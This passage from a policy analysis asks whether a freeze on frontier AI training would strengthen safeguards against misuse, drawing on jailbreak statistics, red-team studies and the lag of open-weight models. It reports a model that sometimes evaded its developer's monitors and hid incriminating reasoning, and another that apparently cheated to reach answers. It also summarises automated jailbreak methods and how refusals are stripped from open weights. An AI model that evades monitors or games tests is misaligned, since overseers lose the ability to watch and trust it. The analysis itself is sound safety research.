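One team's time would still be noisy because, under the K/T formula, the wait for the next jailbreak is partly luck. Times of 7 and 12 hours could easily come from equally strong systems. Several teams would have to repeat the test and publish their hours, including those in which they found nothing. They would also need to agree on what counts as a universal jailbreak. FAR.AI requires success on 75% of the requests in a subject, while OpenAI's count for GPT-5.6 required success on only several requests.

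FAR.AI's researchers judged whether answers were detailed and relevant but not whether they were correct, which matters because some jailbreaks make a model's answers less accurate. AISI reports that its universal jailbreaks drew answers nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards. Timm and colleagues cite recent research suggesting that this loss of accuracy disappears as models become more capable.

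*Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report from the AI governance research group GovAI, notes that there is no agreed way to judge whether such safeguards work or to compare them across models. Companies and testers could agree on one before a freeze begins. If they waited, they would have no measurements from the start of the freeze to compare later ones with.

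## What keeps moving when training stops

A freeze would stop closed models from becoming more capable, but attackers would keep learning and their tools would improve. Developers not bound by the freeze could release stronger models. Defenders would also lose a source of progress, because some recent gains in robustness came with new models.

### Attackers keep what they learn

A new release makes some known jailbreaks stop working, and attackers would not face that setback during a freeze. Jailbreaks also spread. UK AISI broke one model in 10 minutes using a public attack that others had already done the slow work of developing.

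Attackers can also practise on other models. *AutoRISE* (2026) describes an automated system in which AI agents improve a whole attack strategy instead of single requests. In tests on 11 models from five families, the system's success rate on models the agents had not practised on was 17 percentage points higher than that of the best of eight existing methods. Succeeding in a research test is easier than finding a universal jailbreak for a well-guarded product, but the results suggest that an attacker could practise on an unmonitored model and use what they learned against a frozen one.

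Attackers have also become better at avoiding the jailbreak tax, the loss of ability that jailbreaks tend to cause. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured this loss for 28 jailbreaks on five benchmarks. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, lost an average of 33.1% of its performance, but Opus 4.6, at its highest reasoning setting, lost only 7.7%. Performance fell more on tasks that need a lot of reasoning than on tasks that mostly need recall. The strongest jailbreak against deployed classifiers got past them almost every time and barely reduced the model's performance.

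Zhu and colleagues at Anthropic advise developers not to rely on the tax when arguing that a frontier model is safe. A freeze would stop capability gains from shrinking the tax further, but little of it remains at Opus 4.6's level of capability.

In the worked example from the section on arithmetic, attackers could expect 1.4 breaks in a frozen year with a carry-over of 0.5. If their tools improved steadily, so that an hour's work achieved three times as much at the end of the year as at the start, they could expect about 2.6 breaks. If defenders' tools improved equally fast, attackers could expect about 2.0, which is still above 1.4 because better tools don't add to the testing defenders had already done when the freeze began. All of these are well below the 4.5 breaks expected in a year without a freeze, so attackers' learning would reduce the benefit of a freeze but not eliminate it, at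 least at this pace.

### Frozen models can look for weaknesses too

AI models are among the better tools for attacking safeguards. In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models*, an attacker model working without any human expert drew about 3,200 harmful answers from three Claude models. The count includes only answers that at least four of five judge models, each from a different company, rated harmful. The attacks cost little to run, and a freeze would not raise that cost.

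Defenders use models in the same way, as OpenAI did when it tested Astra. Developers can run their best models without safeguards, and they can often use a new model internally before anyone outside has it. They would keep the first advantage during a freeze but lose the second once they had released everything they had trained, and attackers would then be working with tools of the same generation.

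Security fixes for ordinary software also give attackers information. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, studied the patch gap, the time between a developer publishing a security fix and users receiving it. They gave GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, fixes that Mozilla had published for Firefox but not yet shipped. The model turned them into working exploits for six releases at roughly $1,000 each.

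Defenders could use a pause to repair the flaws that AI models have found, which is one of the better arguments for pausing. But published fixes also give attackers more to study, so the repairs help only where users get them quickly. Safeguards on a closed model have less of this problem, because the developer can change a classifier on its own servers without publishing the change.

### How far behind open-weight models are

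An attacker who can't get past a closed model's safeguards can use an open-weight model instead. How much worse off that leaves the attacker depends on how long open-weight models take to match the best closed ones.

Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines results from many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In May 2026 it reported that the best open-weight models had trailed the closed frontier by an average of four months since January. The average gap in score was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Its *Open-weight models* page lists an October 2025 estimate of around three months.

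Estimates for cybersecurity are a little longer, and they disagree about the details:

- UK AISI tested GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, and DeepSeek's V4-Pro. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the lag is 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The shorter figure comes from tests of particular skills and the longer one from simulated attacks on whole networks.
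- CAISI found GLM-5.2 about level with Claude Opus 4.6 on cyber tasks, a lag of four months, but only level with GPT-5.2 overall, a lag of six.
- Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, put GLM-5.3 where the closed frontier had stood 6 to 7 months earlier.

The true lag may be longer than public tests suggest. *How far behind are open models* compares public benchmarks with private ones, whose questions developers can't train on, and concludes that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If that applies to Epoch AI's four-month figure, the lag could be closer to eight months. All of these figures measure general ability or hacking, and AISI warns against extending its results to other subjects, so they are weak evidence of how far open-weight models lag in biology.

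### A freeze that binds open-weight developers, and one that doesn't

Hardening a closed model keeps dangerous capabilities from attackers only to the extent that jailbreaking it would let them do more than they could with the best free alternative. If they would gain nothing, stronger safeguards only make misuse somewhat less convenient.

If the freeze binds everyone and open-weight models stay 8 index points behind, a jailbreak of a closed model would be as useful to an attacker in the twelfth month as in the first. Hardening helps most in this case because the capability the safeguards protect would stay just as useful to attackers while the safeguards got harder to break.

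If the freeze binds only the companies with closed frontier models, open-weight models would catch up. If their recent lag holds, they would reach the frozen frontier in about four months. That may be too fast, because they would have to gain 8 points on Epoch AI's index, or 2 points a month. Between December 2025 and April 2026, from DeepSeek-V3.2 to Kimi K2.6, they gained about 5 points in a little under five months. At that rate, they would need about seven months.

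| Months into the freeze | Gap if open-weight developers stop too | Gap if they continue and catch up in 4 months | Gap if they continue and catch up in 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 points | 8 | 8 |
| 2 | 8 | 4 | 5.7 |
| 4 | 8 | 0 | 3.4 |
| 6 | 8 | 0 | 1.1 |
| 12 | 8 | 0 | 0 |

Adding up the gap between closed and open-weight models over the year gives a rough measure of how much safeguards can protect. The total is 96 point-months if everyone stops training, 16 if open-weight developers continue and catch up in four months, and 28 if they take seven. By this measure, hardening closed models would matter between a sixth and a third as much in a freeze that leaves out open-weight developers as in one that includes them. The index wasn't built to measure harm, and a small lead in building exploits could be more useful to a criminal than a large lead in mathematics, so only the broad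 difference between the two freezes deserves any trust.

Hardening is slow, and most of its benefit comes late in the year. In the worked example, about half of the frozen year's expected breaks fall in the first four months. During those months the freeze prevents about 0.8 breaks, compared with 3.1 over the whole year. By the time the safeguards are much stronger, attackers could have free access to a model as capable as the frozen one.

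The speed at which open-weight developers catch up could change during a freeze. They learn from closed models, partly by collecting the models' answers and training on them, as three Chinese companies did with Claude through fraudulent accounts. The frozen models would stay online, so this could continue. But developers that have been following others' work may slow down as they catch up and have less left to follow. It's unclear which effect would be larger.

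### What it would take to bind them

A halt to training models "more capable than today's best" would not hold the gap at 8 points, even if every developer obeyed it, because an open-weight developer could still train a model as good as today's best. To keep the gap open, the agreement would have to cap each developer at its current level, or ban publishing the weights of models above some level lower than today's best. It would be harder to persuade the companies and countries that are behind to accept either rule, because it would lock in their position.

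The agreement would also have to cover post-training, the further training that a model gets after its first and largest run. According to Z.ai's model card for *GLM-5.3*, the model uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, and every gain came from post-training. It scored more than twice as high as GLM-5.2 on tests of exploiting vulnerabilities, and Z.ai says its cyber ability grew faster than expected. Interconnects' article *GLM-5.3* reports that the model beat Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol on some benchmarks with about 750 billion parameters, a third as many as Kimi K3. Z.ai announced it in August, two months after GLM-5.2. A freeze that counted only large new training runs would not have covered GLM-5.3.

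The White House has a voluntary framework for reviewing some closed frontier models for cyber risk, but it reportedly doesn't cover open-source models so far, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

### Weights that nobody can patch

Even if a freeze bound every developer, models whose weights are already public would stay in circulation. AISI points out that the developer of such a model permanently loses the ability to monitor users, ban them or improve the safeguards, because people can copy the weights and run them on private machines. The copied weights keep their refusal training, but anyone who has them can often reverse it easily.

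Z.ai's handling of GLM-5.3 shows how little a developer can do to strengthen a model's safeguards once its weights are public. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company delayed publishing the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls. Six weeks after the announcement, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026) that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. The same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. The developer of a closed model could have responded with a patch, but Z.ai could at most publish an improved version, and users could keep the old one.

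Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which sells a competing product. They also say that GLM-5.3 can build complete exploits on its own, as Claude Mythos Preview could five months earlier. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reports that GLM-5.3 refused none of the offensive tasks in a test by the security company Irregular but completed only 3 of 13 scenarios. This supports the point about safeguards but suggests more limited capability.

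Better free models would lower the severity ratings of a frozen model's jailbreaks without making anyone safer, because criminals would be doing the same things with a different model. Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that criminals' use of free models has already begun to matter more than the guarded frontier models. He says a capable model that criminals can run privately could help them at many stages of an attack, without any company monitoring them.

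Hardening closed models would still do some good after open models caught up. Running a model with hundreds of billions of parameters takes expensive hardware or a willing host, and many people who misuse AI will use whatever chatbot they already have. But cost isn't much of a barrier to a serious attacker. AISI estimates that one long simulated attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, at the developers' advertised prices.

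AISI treats the lag as time for defenders with the best closed models to prepare before everyone has something similar. If a freeze left out open-weight developers, defenders would probably do better to spend those four to seven months fixing software and getting the fixes installed than perfecting the closed models' safeguards. Free models help them with that too. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during the July attack, and its chief executive, Clem Delangue, thinks the systems that stop one attack can stop many others. A critic in the same Next Web article replies that a ransomware gang can change tactics within a week, which is faster than a hospital can.

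### Robustness that came with a new model

Astra's results on OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests are the clearest sign of what defenders could lose in a freeze. Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, released two months earlier, so the share that got through fell nearly fivefold.

Whether a pause would have prevented this gain depends on where it came from. OpenAI says its work on GPT-5.6 mostly improved the system around the model, which a developer could also do during a freeze. For Astra, it invested more in the model itself through new training techniques, and its *Safety overview* (2026) reports that the improvement also holds over longer tasks.

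Refusal training comes after the main training run, so a developer could probably apply the new techniques to an older model if the wording of the pause allows it. Retraining GPT-5.6 Sol with Astra's techniques and running the same jailbreak tests on it would directly test whether they work on an older model, but neither of OpenAI's accounts reports such an experiment. If the retrained Sol stayed near 59%, the gain would have depended on Astra's greater ability, perhaps because a more capable model is better at recognising the purpose of a disguised request.

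Alaga and Schuett's suggested cap on capability gains from safety training would need enforcement, because post-training can add a lot of capability, as it did for GLM-5.3. The developer could run the same capability tests before and after retraining, with safeguards off, and discard any retrained version whose scores rose by more than an agreed amount. This is workable for refusal training on a narrow subject. It is harder when the same round of training improves both safety and ability, a combination developers have good reason to want.

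Other improvements have to be made earlier in training. OpenAI says that Astra's better alignment comes partly from changes to the data in its first training run. A developer can't add those changes to a finished model and would have to train a new one from scratch, aiming for the same capability. A literal reading of the freeze permits this, but it would cost a great deal of money for a product no more capable than the one it replaced, and an inspector would have trouble telling it apart from an ordinary attempt at a stronger model.

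New models can also weaken safeguards. OpenAI found that Astra controls its written reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to put incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to evade the company's monitors, it sometimes succeeded. A freeze in July would have kept GPT-5.6 Sol, whose reasoning is easier to monitor but whose refusals are weaker. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 also lost some of Fable 5's protection, so defenders can't assume that each release will help them.

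### The objection that a pause breaks the feedback loop

Some opponents of a pause think it would damage safety work. Engineers rarely get a complicated system right the first time. They build it, watch it fail, repair it, and use what they learned to build the next one. These opponents argue that a pause would confine researchers to models they already know how to handle, while the dangers that matter lie in models nobody has built.

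As evidence, the objectors cite the years before large language models arrived around 2020, when safety researchers had little to experiment on and, in the objectors' view, produced theory that mostly failed. Like Alaga and Schuett, the objectors also expect capability to jump when a pause ends, partly because chips would have kept improving. Safety teams would then face a much stronger model without having worked on the ones in between.

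The first part of the objection is much weaker for misuse than for alignment. A frozen model with many millions of users still fails every day, and its developer can learn from those failures. The objectors themselves separate the two problems, since a well-meaning system can still be tricked, as people can. The history is also hard to apply here because researchers would now have the 2026 models to study, as Amodei points out.

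The second part is more serious, and the worked example shows when it would matter. A frozen year at a carry-over of 0.5 prevents about 3.1 breaks and brings the testing total to 68,000 hours. If the first model after the pause is as large a step as the 6.5 prevented releases combined, only 0.5^6.5 of that testing, or about 1%, would still count, leaving roughly 750 hours. Attackers could then expect about 2.5 breaks in the next 8 weeks instead of the usual 0.69. They would gain about 2.4 extra breaks before the cycle settled down again, over three quarters of the number the pause had prevented.

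A smaller jump does far less damage. If the first new model were half as large a step, about 7,100 hours would still count, close to the 8,000 an ordinary release starts with, and there would be about 0.1 extra breaks. So the objection depends on the size of the first step, which the terms for ending a pause could limit. For example, governments could allow capability to rise in stages, with a round of testing at each.

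The developer could also test the new model privately for longer. At 1,000 hours a week, it would take about seven weeks to get from 750 hours back to 8,000. That is a short delay after a year's pause, but a company that had waited that long to launch would be strongly tempted to skip the extra testing.

Some of the loss would remain even then. Testers can't look for misuse of an ability that no model has yet, and Anthropic could not have learned from any amount of work on Fable 5 exactly which new topics its classifiers would need to cover for a much stronger successor.

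### Paying for safeguards with nothing to launch

The case for hardening assumes that companies would spend the extra time on it. Much of the current pressure to improve safeguards comes from launches. Anthropic, for example, moved staff to cyber safeguards just before it released Fable 5. Companies' own safety policies also require them to add protections when a new model crosses a danger threshold. In a freeze, that would happen only if testers discovered that they had underestimated an existing model.

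With no better model to sell, companies would have more reason to cut costs as well as false positives. OpenAI says that monitoring Astra for misaligned actions whenever it uses tools has a "significant compute cost". A company in a price war would be likely to scrutinize that expense.

The pressure would be even stronger if the freeze left out open-weight developers. During the suspension of Fable 5 in June, South China Morning Post's *How Anthropic’s Fable 5 shutdown could help China’s Zhipu GLM-5.2 gain ground* described an opening for Chinese competitors. A customer whose legitimate request a closed model keeps blocking could switch to a free model of equal ability that blocks almost nothing. The closed developer would have an incentive to narrow its safety margin just as its safeguards protected less and less.

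Some of the best safeguard work so far didn't depend on a launch, including Anthropic's August update to Fable 5 and UK AISI's 2025 biology rounds with OpenAI. OpenAI and Anthropic both have teams on call around the clock for new jailbreak reports. A company that isn't paying for ever larger training runs would also have money and computing power to spare, and some of the researchers who train frontier models could work on classifiers instead, unless they left for a developer outside the freeze.

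The June suspension also showed that a reported jailbreak can take a company's main product off the market. That threat applies even without a launch, but it gives companies an incentive to keep jailbreaks from becoming public, which they could do by discouraging outside researchers from publishing rather than by preventing jailbreaks.

A pause agreement could replace the missing deadline with one of its own. Borrowing Alaga and Schuett's idea of a safety threshold for resuming work, it could let a developer train its next model only after outside testers had spent an agreed number of hours on the current one without finding a universal jailbreak. Being allowed to train the next model would then be the developer's strongest commercial reason to harden the current one. The developer would also have a reason to look for lenient testers, so someone else would have to choose them.
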